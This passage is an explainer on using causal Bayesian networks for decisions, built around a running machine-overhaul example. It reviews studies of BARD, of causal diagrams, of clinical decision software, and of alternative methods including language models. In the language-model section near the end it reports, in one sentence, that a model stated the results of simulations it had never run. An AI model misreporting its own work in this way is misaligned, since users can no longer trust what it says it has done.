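- The range that the mechanics accept for some entry includes the point at which the decision changes, and no affordable inspection or trial would narrow it. She can then report the limit (overhaul if more than one machine in five is worn) and say that the choice depends on a judgement.
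- The choice depends on a row for which there are neither records nor experience, so that a default setting or a guess decides it.
- People who know the machines disagree about the direction of an arrow, and the best option is different in their graphs.
- Somebody can name a common cause of past overhauls and failures that the graph leaves out, and it would need to be only moderately strong to change the decision.
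- The answer depends heavily on an entry close to 0 or 1 that an expert gave as a round number.
- She knows something important about this particular machine, such as a crack in its casing, that no variable in the network can represent.

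## Do people decide better with a causal network?

Even a sound network improves decisions only if someone reads it and acts on the result. In experiments, novices who calculated with a network answered probability questions much better than those without one, but people who only looked at a causal diagram often chose worse than people who saw no diagram. Hospitals have also tried out networks that advise doctors and nurses, with modest gains.

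### Novices who built their own networks

Most of the evidence on building networks comes from one project. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software to help analysts weigh evidence, and a team of Australian and British researchers built a web application called BARD. Its users choose the variables, draw the arrows, fill in the probability tables, try out scenarios and write a report. Groups can do this together, commenting anonymously on each other's drafts under the Delphi method.

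Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested SoloBARD, a version for individuals. Fifty-nine people spent two days in a laboratory on three invented problems in the style of intelligence analysis. Twenty-nine used SoloBARD, and the other 30 had blank Word documents and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for explaining them properly. The SoloBARD users earned 48% of the points and the others 32%. The gap was wider on the questions that asked directly for an answer, 48% against 20%.

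Researchers compare such gaps across problems by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation of the control group's scores. This effect size was 0.85 for the whole report and 1.62 for the direct questions. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The SoloBARD users still missed more than half of the points, and some of their lead may come from extra training, since they had 3.5 hours and the control group had 1.5.

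The team's problems contain features that are known to mislead people. Kernel Error depends on explaining away, as in the example of Apple Jack's tree. Cyberattack includes two pieces of evidence whose errors are linked, so the second adds less than it seems to.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, used both problems to test the full system. They began with 256 people and assigned them at random, 198 to 25 teams with BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The individuals also had a guide to good reasoning, and online seminars taught them pen-and-paper methods that were enough, in principle, to solve every problem. Over five weeks the participants worked through an introductory problem about smoking and cancer, then the other two in two parts each:

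| Problem | Points available | Average, teams with BARD | Average, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

The effect sizes were 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 for the three problems. The largest gap came in the second part of Kernel Error, which introduces explaining away. The teams were well ahead on Cyberattack but earned at most a third of the points. Markers could have favoured BARD's neater reports, so the researchers disguised some reports from each group as the other's and found no sign that layout affected the marks.

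### What the BARD trials leave open

The trial compared teams with individuals, so it can't separate the effect of the network from that of teamwork. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If five people worked separately without a network, and their scores followed the same bell curve as other individuals' scores, the best of their five reports would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical individual's. Real teams don't always recognise their best report, but teamwork alone could account for a good part of an effect of 1.4 to 2.2. Korb and colleagues think teams with ordinary software would have been highly unlikely to match the BARD teams, but they did not test this. SoloBARD's 0.85 is the better guide to what a network adds for one person.

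About half of the participants dropped out, and in the last week 28 of the 58 individuals and 105 of the 198 team members completed the task. Dropout probably didn't create the gap. If weaker participants were more likely to give up, the average of the remaining individuals would rise, whereas a team that lost a weak member would hand in much the same report. But the results describe only people who persist with a task like this, and many don't. IARPA's larger test of BARD and three rival systems relied on volunteers, and so many left that the agency stopped it early.

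The choice of problems limits the result more. Korb and colleagues describe the study's problems as ideally suited to Bayesian networks, and the problem texts supplied every probability that the participants needed. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator because it combines people's beliefs correctly but can't fix errors in them. A team that did well has shown that it could calculate the manager's 17.5% and 35% from her tables, but not that it could have elicited the tables from her mechanics or noticed that wear influenced which machines they overhauled.

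A separate experiment by the same project comes closer to the second task. Fergus Bolger and colleagues asked people to choose the variables and arrows for a problem, showed them graphs that supposedly came from other members of their group, and let them revise their own. The revised graphs were closer to the correct one, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. But the researchers supplied the list of variables and had selected the other graphs beforehand, so nobody had to think of a common cause missing from the list.

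None of these experiments asked anyone to choose between options with costs. They measured only probabilities and explanations, which a good decision needs.

### People who only saw a diagram

Research on everyday decisions has tested causal diagrams without any software. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans on an online task marketplace to advise Jane, who has just started college and doesn't want to gain weight. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct, and 88.8% of the people who saw only the question chose it. The figure was 82.7% among those who also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and 80.1% among those who saw the same causes in a diagram with plus and minus signs on the arrows.

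The wrong answers suggest that the diagram misled some people. It listed exercise as a cause of a healthy weight and social life as an indirect influence on it. With the diagram, 14.5% of people chose the weekend walk, compared with 9.1% without it, and 4.4% told Jane to avoid her friends, compared with 0.9%. A plus sign shows that exercise helps, but not that half an hour a week helps much less than a better diet. Somebody who already knew this could overlook it when using the diagram.

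Zheng and colleagues then looked for people whom a diagram would help. They asked about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and wants to avoid insulin injections, and separated respondents who had the disease from those who did not. Later experiments repeated these questions and added new ones about retirement savings and preventing diabetes:

| Question and respondents | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
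|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without diabetes, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% |
| preventing diabetes, people without diabetes | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| preventing diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 100% | 41.7% |

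The first five rows compare people who saw a diagram with people who received no information, and the last three combine people who saw a diagram with people who read a text.

Diagrams also changed how confident people were. The share who were very confident in their answer fell from 83% to 70% on the question about Jane's weight, where the diagram also made people less accurate, but rose from 42% to 69% among people without diabetes on Bob's question, where it made them more accurate.

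Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps people in an unfamiliar domain and can hurt them in a familiar one. The first claim has good support from Bob's question, where the gain appeared twice in large groups, but not from the question about preventing diabetes. The evidence about people who have diabetes is thin. Only 23 answered Bob's question, and the drop from 61.5% to 50.0% could easily be chance. On prevention, all seven without extra information answered correctly, compared with five of the twelve with it. On retirement savings, people did worse with causal information whether or not they had ever managed a retirement plan, so personal experience can't be the whole explanation, though a general sense of knowing the subject might be.

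An inability to read diagrams doesn't explain the losses either. Zheng and colleagues also asked about a conveyor belt with coloured switches, music-making robots and aliens that plant thoughts in each other's minds. People have no prior beliefs about these, and they answered 81% of the questions correctly from a diagram and 79% from a text.

### Showing only the part that matters

Perhaps people do badly with a diagram because they can't tell which arrows matter to their decision. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested this with questions on topics from saving money to choosing a college. Some participants saw a full diagram of 12 variables and up to 16 arrows, some saw only the few arrows that led to the correct answer, and some saw no diagram. Averaged over 12 topics, participants answered 72.5% of questions correctly with the short diagram, 60.4% with the full one and 59.0%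 with none.

In two further experiments, the researchers narrowed down the cause. Accuracy was 81% when they coloured the relevant arrows in the full diagram orange, and 65% without the colour. People could therefore cope with the extra information as long as they knew where to look. But in another group, adding just two variables to the short diagram lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 63.3%, which was not reliably better than accuracy with no diagram.

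Kleinberg and Marsh had to know the correct answer before they could decide which arrows to leave out of the short diagrams, so the diagrams partly reveal the answer. Such diagrams are useful for explaining a recommendation that somebody has already worked out, but of little use for reaching one.

A short diagram can also lead people to choose a poor option. In one question, Daniel wanted to lose weight, and the diagram showed a chain from food advertising to diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised him to add vegetables to his cooking and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. With the short diagram, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% the commercials. Suppose skipping commercials improves his diet half the time and a better diet lowers his weight half the time. Changing his diet directly then works in one case out of two, and skipping the commercials in one out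 of four. The arrows don't show these probabilities. Kleinberg and Marsh don't count either answer as wrong, because an early cause in a larger diagram may act through several paths. In a simple chain, though, the nearer cause is the safer choice.

In the last experiment, 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question. They asked for the short diagram 42% of the time and for no diagram 21% of the time. They answered correctly 80% of the time with the short diagram and 65% of the time without one, but because people chose for themselves, the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who wanted no diagram were the most confident, and across all participants the more confident people were slightly less accurate.

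### When the diagram disagrees with what people believe

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions each about weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and had them explain their choices. Each question came with a causal text, a causal diagram or neither, chosen at random. People answered correctly 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% with the text and 50.1% with the diagram.

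In explaining their choices, people went well beyond the diagram's arrows and considered side effects, how hard an option would be to keep up, and their own lives. One participant thought that spreading savings over many products would raise the risk because so many investments would be hard to track, although the diagram showed diversification as a way to lower risk. Among people given no causal information, those who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or practicality were more often right. Among people given a diagram, these kinds of reasoning were no longer associated with correct answers, and those who said they had relied only on the information provided did better.

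Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the information with people's existing beliefs. Among those who read a text, people whose beliefs partly matched it were more often wrong, and people whose beliefs didn't match it at all were more often right. One explanation is that people with a partial match have to reconcile two accounts, while people with a complete mismatch can pick one. The pattern was not statistically significant for diagrams, and the study was exploratory. It also didn't measure what people actually knew, so someone with correct knowledge and someone with a firm misconception could fall into the same group.

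The scoring also raises a doubt, because in all of these studies a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the researchers' model of the domain. In one question, Robert wants to lower his risk of diabetes, and the choice is between taking medication for his high blood pressure, which is the correct answer, and walking instead of driving twice a month. A sceptic might reply that high blood pressure can accompany diabetes even if treating it doesn't prevent diabetes. That caution rests on the difference between observing a variable and setting it, but the experiment would count it as a mistake.

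Conflict with prior belief and uncertainty about which arrows matter probably both reduce accuracy. The evidence for uncertainty is stronger, because accuracy rose when Kleinberg and Marsh changed only the colour of the arrows. Conflict alone would not explain that improvement, since people saw the same claims in both versions.

### Calculating with a network and looking at its picture

The two groups of studies contradict each other less than the headline figures suggest, because they tested different aids. SoloBARD did the probability calculations for its users, whereas a diagram leaves them to the reader and omits the numbers they require. The manager's graph, with arrows from wear and from the overhaul to failure, looks the same whether an overhaul costs 10 thousand euros or 20 thousand, so it can't show her which choice is better. She should order the overhaul at 10 thousand but not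 at 20 thousand, when the expected cost is 37.5 thousand with the overhaul and 35 thousand without it.

The studies differ in other ways too, so this can't be the only explanation. The BARD problems were invented, so participants had no beliefs about the events to get in the way. They also had hours of training, whereas the people who saw diagrams read a short page of instructions. A fair test would give experienced people a working network for a decision in their own field, such as mechanics deciding about overhauls, and compare them with colleagues who had only the records. The software might help them as it helped novices, or they might override it whenever it contradicted their experience.

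Until somebody runs that test, it makes sense to let the software do the calculation and to use the graph mainly for building the model and explaining the result. The manager could show the finance director the expected costs, with the arrows that produce the difference between them highlighted in colour. The mechanics should see the full graph, because their job is to find what is missing from it.

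### Antibiotic advice from a causal network

Doctors often have to prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. TREAT, a program built around a causal probabilistic network (another name for a causal Bayesian network), uses a patient's details to calculate how likely different infections and bacteria are. It then weighs the benefit of each antibiotic against its drawbacks, including side effects and future resistance, and recommends a treatment, which the doctor can override.

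In 2006, Mical Paul, Leonard Leibovici and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of TREAT with 2,326 patients on 15 wards in Israel, Germany and Italy. They assigned whole wards to use the program or continue as usual, since a doctor who had seen its advice for one patient might apply it to the next. Among patients whose bacteria the laboratory later identified, 73% on the TREAT wards had received an antibiotic that worked against those bacteria, compared with 64% on the other wards. Patients on the TREAT wards also had shorter stays, and their doctors used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance.

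Better prescribing should save lives, but the trial was too small to show a difference in deaths after one month. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, therefore followed the 1,683 patients at the Israeli hospital for six months. On the TREAT wards 74% survived, compared with 71% on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 840 patients, but reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points would take roughly 3,500 per group, and more after allowing for the tendency of patients on the same ward to resemble each other.

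Leibovici and colleagues also compared the control group with only those patients whose doctors had followed the advice. Survival among these patients was 77%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But this comparison has the same flaw as the firm's maintenance log. Doctors decided when to follow the advice, and they may have overridden it for patients who were unusually ill. The remaining patients would then have survived more often even without TREAT. The comparison of whole wards doesn't have this problem, and it leaves the effect on survival uncertain.

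Hatton, Quarton and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing*, reviewed 15 studies of such software, including both TREAT reports. For the same reason, they excluded studies that only compared doctors who followed the advice with doctors who did not. The pooled results gave good evidence that the software reduces broad-spectrum prescribing. The odds of death were 24% lower with the software, but this evidence was weak and compatible with anything from 43% lower to 1% higher.

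Two of the later trials in the review were far larger than TREAT's. They randomly assigned 59 American hospitals and covered about 224,000 patients with pneumonia or urinary infections. Hatton and colleagues distinguish programs that follow fixed rules from those that use a statistical algorithm, without singling out causal networks. Their pooled results therefore show what software can do for prescribing, but not whether a causal network does it better than other programs.

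### A network that predicts falls

The other hospital system predicts which patients will fall. *Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* (Cho, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of it on 12 wards in South Korea. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026), nurses on some wards received alerts from a Bayesian network and suggestions for preventing falls, while nurses on other wards used an assessment based on STRATIFY, an established risk score. The study covered 42,476 admissions and compared how fall rates changed over time on the two sets of wards. The wards were not assigned at random, so other changes on one set could have affected the comparison.

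A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reports that falls became less frequent, particularly among patients over 65, but that the network was not associated with a significant reduction. The comparison was demanding because the other wards already had a way of spotting patients at risk. To show a benefit, the network had to improve on that assessment, and the nurses had to use the improvement to prevent falls.

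Kosmidis and colleagues stress that a study like this measures the combined effect of a model and everything people do in response to it. A precise prediction helps little if nurses already know who is unsteady or have no time for extra rounds. A risk score also doesn't show whom a precaution would help. Among worn machines, those at highest risk benefit most from an overhaul, but risk and benefit don't go together in general. Kosmidis and colleagues cite a study of 21 American hospitals in which nurses telephoned patients after discharge. The patients most likely to return were not the ones the calls helped most. By the study's estimate, choosing patients by expected benefit would have prevented up to 4,458 readmissions a year, compared with about 1,246 under the hospitals' actual choice.

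### What keeps people from using networks

Learning the method takes time. Commercial courses in building Bayesian networks last two or three days. The BARD team cut compulsory training to two hours of online lessons, but 29% of the people assigned to BARD still left before finishing it, compared with 12% of the control group, which had less to learn. In IARPA's abandoned test, the longer a system's training lasted, the more volunteers gave up during it.

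A program also has to fit into the work of the people who use it. Hatton and colleagues considered only software linked to the hospital's electronic patient records, and they excluded some other systems because nobody had put them into clinical practice. A doctor who must type a patient's details into a separate program has a reason not to open it. The fall-risk network avoided this sort of obstacle by sending alerts to the nurses who would act on them.

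The experiment with a choice of diagrams suggests that people who feel sure of themselves may not want help. Those who accept it may lose trust if the model looks incomplete, since Kleinberg and colleagues found in earlier work that people trusted a causal diagram less when it left out something they expected to see. This is a problem for anyone presenting a network's result, because the short diagrams that improve decisions are also the most likely to leave things out. In the 2023 study, people with graduate degrees who chose the short diagram answered 65% of questions correctly, while people with less education who chose it answered about 79% correctly. Kleinberg and Marsh suspect that the graduates distrusted such simple information, though they didn't test this.

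Whether a network is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Participants in the BARD trials spent hours on each problem, although the problem text gave them every number. A manager would also have to question the mechanics and check their answers. If she would otherwise have trusted the log and left the machine alone, the network saves her 7,500 euros on average. A few days of a consultant's time could cost that much. For a fleet of 200 machines, the same model would save 1.5 million euros.

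## When does another method serve the decision better?

A consultant's fee can use up most of what a network saves on one machine, so the manager has reason to look for a cheaper method, which is sometimes also the better one.

### A few choices in sequence

If the manager has one or two choices to make, she could use a decision tree. The tree starts with her first choice and branches at every choice and chance event in the order she meets them. Each path ends in a cost. She works backwards from the ends, averaging the costs at each chance event and keeping the cheapest branch at each choice.

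Suppose she can order the inspection described earlier before deciding on the overhaul. Without the inspection, the decision tree has four paths, because each of the two options can end in failure or no failure. With it, there are eight, because each of the two possible reports leads to the same four. All twelve paths fit on a sheet of paper. The tree can also leave out the report when she doesn't order an inspection, whereas an influence diagram needs an extra "no report" state.

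A tree does need probabilities in the order she learns things, such as the chance of a clean report and then the chance of failure after one. The mechanics know how often an inspection misses wear, not how often machines fail after a clean report, so someone has to calculate the tree's probabilities with Bayes' rule.

A decision tree grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten two-state variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and if all ten are chance events, the tree needs 1,023 probabilities. A network of the same variables needs at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 probabilities if no node has more than two parents. Under the same limit, an eleventh two-state variable doubles the number of paths in the tree but adds at most four probabilities to the network.

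### Events that the choice can't affect

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, which is the same with or without the umbrella. In the formula for expected cost, the probability of the outcome no longer depends on the option:

$$EC(o) = \sum_f C(o, f) \times P(f)$$

When a decision needs only a forecast, any accurate method will do, whether it is a regression, a neural network or a barometer. Machine learning will often forecast better than a hand-built Bayesian network, because it can use thousands of variables and needs no expert to draw arrows between them.

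Cloud seeding is different because it is meant to change the chance of rain. If seeding costs 10 thousand euros and rain would be worth 200 thousand to a group of farmers, seeding pays when it raises the chance of rain by more than five percentage points. Even an accurate forecast of 30% for an unseeded day doesn't show how much seeding would raise that chance.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg of the diagram experiments) and colleagues made this distinction between prediction problems and causal problems in 2015. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, which draws on interviews, found the distinction less clear in practice, because people use forecasts to choose interventions. A forecast that a student will drop out doesn't show which kind of help would work.

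The manager's decision has a predictive part and a causal part. Her choice doesn't affect today's wear, so a machine-learning model could estimate each machine's probability of wear from sensor readings. She would overhaul the machines whose probability is above 0.2. But that threshold comes from the failure table, which has to be causal.

Forecasting the failure itself is riskier. According to *From algorithms to action*, a model that predicts patients' outcomes assumes that doctors will keep treating them as before. Suppose a sister firm has always overhauled every machine, and its model correctly predicts that 30% of worn machines and 5% of sound ones will fail. The firm decides that overhauls are wasted on machines that will probably do badly anyway, so it overhauls only the sound ones. Worn machines now fail 60% of the time, and sound ones still fail 5% of the time. The model separates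 good machines from bad ones better than before, but the average cost has risen from 27.5 to 37.5 thousand euros, which is more than if the firm had stopped all overhauls.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this problem formally for simple cases with one binary feature, the same past treatment for everyone and a threshold rule. It recommends judging such models by how they change treatment and outcomes rather than by their accuracy.

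*Everything Is Prediction* treats prediction as the basic object of statistics but makes an exception for interventions. It warns about variables that predict an outcome well because they result from it. Orders for spare parts would predict breakdowns very well, but cancelling the orders wouldn't prevent the breakdowns.

### One effect that a trial can measure

When the whole decision depends on one effect that the firm can test, a randomised trial is more trustworthy than any graph. It works even when there are common causes that nobody has thought of. However, the trial would need roughly 520 machines, as calculated earlier, and leaving half of them without an overhaul would cost the firm nearly 2 million euros more than overhauling them.

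A manufacturer with thousands of machines in service could justify that, but a firm with 200 has too few. Testing every combination of five yes-or-no measures would also take 32 groups.

A trial can also fill in one table of a network. Suppose the mechanics record each machine's wear before the coin toss, and the trial covers 200 machines, half of them worn. Each of the four rows of the failure table then gets about 50 machines. If 15 of the 50 worn, overhauled machines fail, the entry is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.065. The manager can still add the mechanics' estimate as imagined cases, as described earlier.

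The table for wear should come from the manager's own fleet, because a trial's average result may not hold elsewhere. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* also mentions this known problem. As with the sturdier machines described earlier, overhauls that pay for themselves where half the machines are worn don't where only 10% are. The separate rows still apply at another plant as long as overhauls work the same way there.

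Trials that never recorded wear can still supply the rows if they took place at plants with different shares of worn machines. Let *a* and *b* be the failure probabilities of worn and sound machines after an overhaul. If half the machines at one plant are worn and 17.5% fail, and a tenth at another are worn and 7.5% fail, then

$$0.5a + 0.5b = 0.175 \qquad 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.075$$

The solution is *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, as in the original table. In practice, sampling errors in the two rates would make this estimate much rougher than one from recorded wear.

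### Causes that run in a circle

A Bayesian network can't contain loops, but many firms' problems do. Take an invented bus company where 15 buses wear out every month. Its workshop can do 40 jobs a month. A fifth of the worn buses break down each month, and each repair takes up two jobs and leaves the bus worn. The workshop spends its remaining jobs on renewing worn buses, one job each. If *w* buses are worn this month, the number next month is

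$$w + 15 - (40 - 0.4w) = 1.4w - 25$$

If 60 buses are worn at the start, the number falls to 59, then 57.6, and after eight months to about 26. If 65 are worn, it rises to 66, then 67.4, and after eight months to about 99, when repairs take up almost the whole workshop. The company needs to know that the turning point is 62.5, which an average over possible outcomes would hide.

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, describes such situations with equations for stocks and flows that a computer steps forward in time. Other simulations follow each bus separately. Cox lists discrete-event simulation as the kind of model that represents realistic delays, such as a part that takes six weeks to arrive.

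A network can represent a loop if the modeller dates the variables, as in the machine example, and copies them for each time step. This month's wear affects this month's failure, which affects next month's wear. Modellers call the result a dynamic Bayesian network. If the rules stay the same from month to month, the machine's network needs only 13 probabilities: one for wear in the first month, four for failure, and eight for next month's wear given this month's wear, overhaul and failure.

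The graph and the calculations grow much faster than the tables. Three variables over a year make 36 nodes with monthly steps and 1,095 with daily ones, and the steps must be short enough to capture the fastest feedback loop. Each month the manager either orders an overhaul or doesn't, and the machine either fails or doesn't, so by the twelfth month her plan could depend on any of 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, possible histories. For one machine, she can replace the history with her current probability of wear, but for 40 machines that compete for the same mechanics, she would need a probability for every combination of worn and sound machines, which is over a trillion.

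Simulation avoids this by following one possible course of events at a time, but it is poorly suited to inferring causes from effects. To find the probable causes of a rare pattern of breakdowns, the analyst has to run the simulation many times and keep only the runs that reproduce the pattern. If one run in a thousand reproduces it, getting a thousand useful runs takes about a million runs. Cox adds that finding the best plan by simulation can also be NP-hard and may require rules of thumb.

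### Graphs that are too tangled to calculate

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a set of yes-or-no statements and a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Cooper's network has a fair coin for each statement, a variable for each condition that depends on the coins for its three statements, and a final variable that is true only if every condition holds. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that was fast for every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known method does that.

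The proof concerns the worst case, and many useful graphs are easy. If only one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, the time grows in proportion to the total size of the tables. If there are several paths, the software groups variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree. The time then depends mainly on the largest cluster, so these graphs can be easy too. In the chest-clinic network, smoking leads to breathlessness through both lung cancer and bronchitis, but no cluster needs more than three variables, which takes a table of eight entries. A square grid in which every variable affects its neighbours is much harder. With 20 × 20 two-state variables, the largest cluster's table has over a million entries, and with 40 × 40 it has over a trillion.

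Making a decision also requires searching over possible plans. A manager who sees five yes-or-no findings before choosing between two options could be in any of 32 situations, which allows 2³², or more than four billion, different plans. If she remembers everything she has seen, she can choose the best option for each situation separately. This doesn't work when several people decide without sharing what they know. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), GeNIe by default calculates the expected utility of every feasible strategy, while Hugin by default stops at a strategy that no change to a single decision rule would improve. Hugin can therefore miss a better strategy that requires changing two people's decision rules at once.

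### When no probabilities are defensible

For some decisions, such as how large to build a reservoir that must last 80 years, nobody can defend a probability for the things that matter most. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out robust decision-making as an alternative in 2003. Analysts run each option through a model under many scenarios, look for options that do acceptably in most of them, and then study the scenarios in which the leading option fails to improve it.

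Suppose the manager has no idea what share of her machines is worn, or whether overhauls help worn machines at all. She compares overhauling every machine, leaving every machine, and inspecting each one for 500 euros and overhauling it only after a report of wear. The last three columns show how much more each option costs than the cheapest of the three in that scenario, in thousands of euros:

| Share worn | Failure if worn and overhauled | Overhaul all | Leave all | Inspect first |
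|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 7.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0 | 8.7 |

If she accepts an extra cost of up to 3, inspecting first is acceptable in seven scenarios, leaving the machine alone in six and overhauling in five. Inspecting first is unacceptable only when at least half the machines are worn and overhauls don't help worn machines, so she should next find out whether overhauls help them.

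The argument against a causal Bayesian network here is that its probability tables need numbers that nobody has, and the single best option it produces looks more certain than it is. *YUKTI* (2026), a system that turns a written description of a situation into an optimisation problem, addresses the same concern about language models. To use a remark such as "cancer doctors respond well to clinical material", a language model has to invent a number, and a plan that is best only at that number is fragile.

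Defenders of networks can reply that choosing the scenarios reintroduces probabilities. If the manager adds three scenarios in which worn machines fail with probability 0.55 after an overhaul, leaving is acceptable in nine of the twelve and inspecting in only eight. Counting scenarios treats them as equally likely, and nobody has justified that assumption either. The method also needs a causal model to work out what happens in each scenario, and here the manager used her network, running it nine times.

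The reply is right about counting but leaves out the more useful half of the method, the search for conditions under which a plan fails. That search needs no weights, and it helps a reservoir planner because the planner can redesign the options, for instance by leaving room to raise the dam later. But the manager's mechanics know enough to rule out most of the nine scenarios, so she would discard information if she treated all nine alike.

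### Asking a language model directly

The manager could also describe her problem to a language model and ask what to do. Studies from 2026 suggest that whether she should have it build a network first depends on which part of the work is difficult.

The best language models no longer need an outside network for the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, the probability of each test result for each class, and a series of results, and asked for updated probabilities. Reasoning models came close to the exact answer, while models that answered without reasoning first were far off. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a sound simulation and matched the correct answer.

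However, the problem text supplied the whole probability model, as in the BARD trials, so this tested calculation. A program that a model writes to simulate the possibilities is also an explicit probability model that a person can check. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping a written record of the model's probabilities, because most of the sets of related probabilities they collected in separate conversations contradicted one another.

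Writing down the graph helps more when the structure is the hard part. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of correlations and independences and asked whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits them. They measured F1, which combines the share of true claims a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. When Qwen3.5-27B first had to write the graph in a fixed format, its score rose from 0.775 to 0.865. Writing a free-prose analysis before the answer lowered its score. GPT-5.4-mini, which already scored 0.85, gained only 0.03. Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph, not from reading it.

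Three other studies compared forecasts or diagnoses:

- Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, had a model list the factors that bear on a question and then combined its estimates in two small networks. On a test of which circumstance supports an outcome more strongly, this scored 0.61, compared with 0.47 for probabilities that the same model gave directly. A larger model answering directly still won on two easier tests. The arrows in their "causal" network run from the outcome to the factors, so it can't predict what changing a factor would do.
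- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, extracted chains of causes from news and other text to forecast events. They dropped chains that largely repeated one another and combined the rest with a noisy-OR. The Brier score improved from 0.253 for direct answers to 0.202. These older models' direct forecasts were therefore no better than always answering 50%.
- Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, let a language model talk to simulated patients while a simple Bayesian network chose the questions and made the diagnosis. With the small GPT-5.4-nano as the interviewer, the system named the right disease for 78% of 50 patients, compared with 60% for the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone.

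The MoBayes comparison favours the network, because the network's tables came from about a million records of the same artificial population as the patients. Kesmen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with tables filled in by a leading language model. In that test, the small model with the network only matched the accuracy of the leading model alone on the cases where each gave a diagnosis, though at about a tenth of the price per token. In their own results, two of the six versions also fall short of their claim that every version beats every stand-alone model on at least two of three benchmarks. The network's clearest advantage is that a hospital can set how sure the system must be before it commits to a diagnosis.

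None of these five studies asked a model to choose between actions that change the outcome. Direct advice on such a choice also depends on what the user wants, which *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate problem. Its system asks investors questions and keeps a probability distribution over their preferences. With simulated investors, its early recommendations were closer to the best portfolio than those of language models alone. Wording may also matter. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model's advice changes when the user describes the same probability as a gain instead of a loss. An expected-cost calculation gives the same result whether the user reports a 17.5% chance of failure or an 82.5% chance of survival.

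*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested language models on writing risk-prediction code for settings where past decisions had shaped the records, as the mechanics' choices shaped the firm's log. In child welfare and healthcare, none of the six models in the first round allowed for this without guidance in the prompt. Some mentioned the problem but wrote code that didn't deal with it adequately. A manager who pastes her log into a chat window and asks whether overhauls are worth the money should therefore add that the mechanics chose which machines to overhaul after looking at them, and check that the calculation uses this fact.
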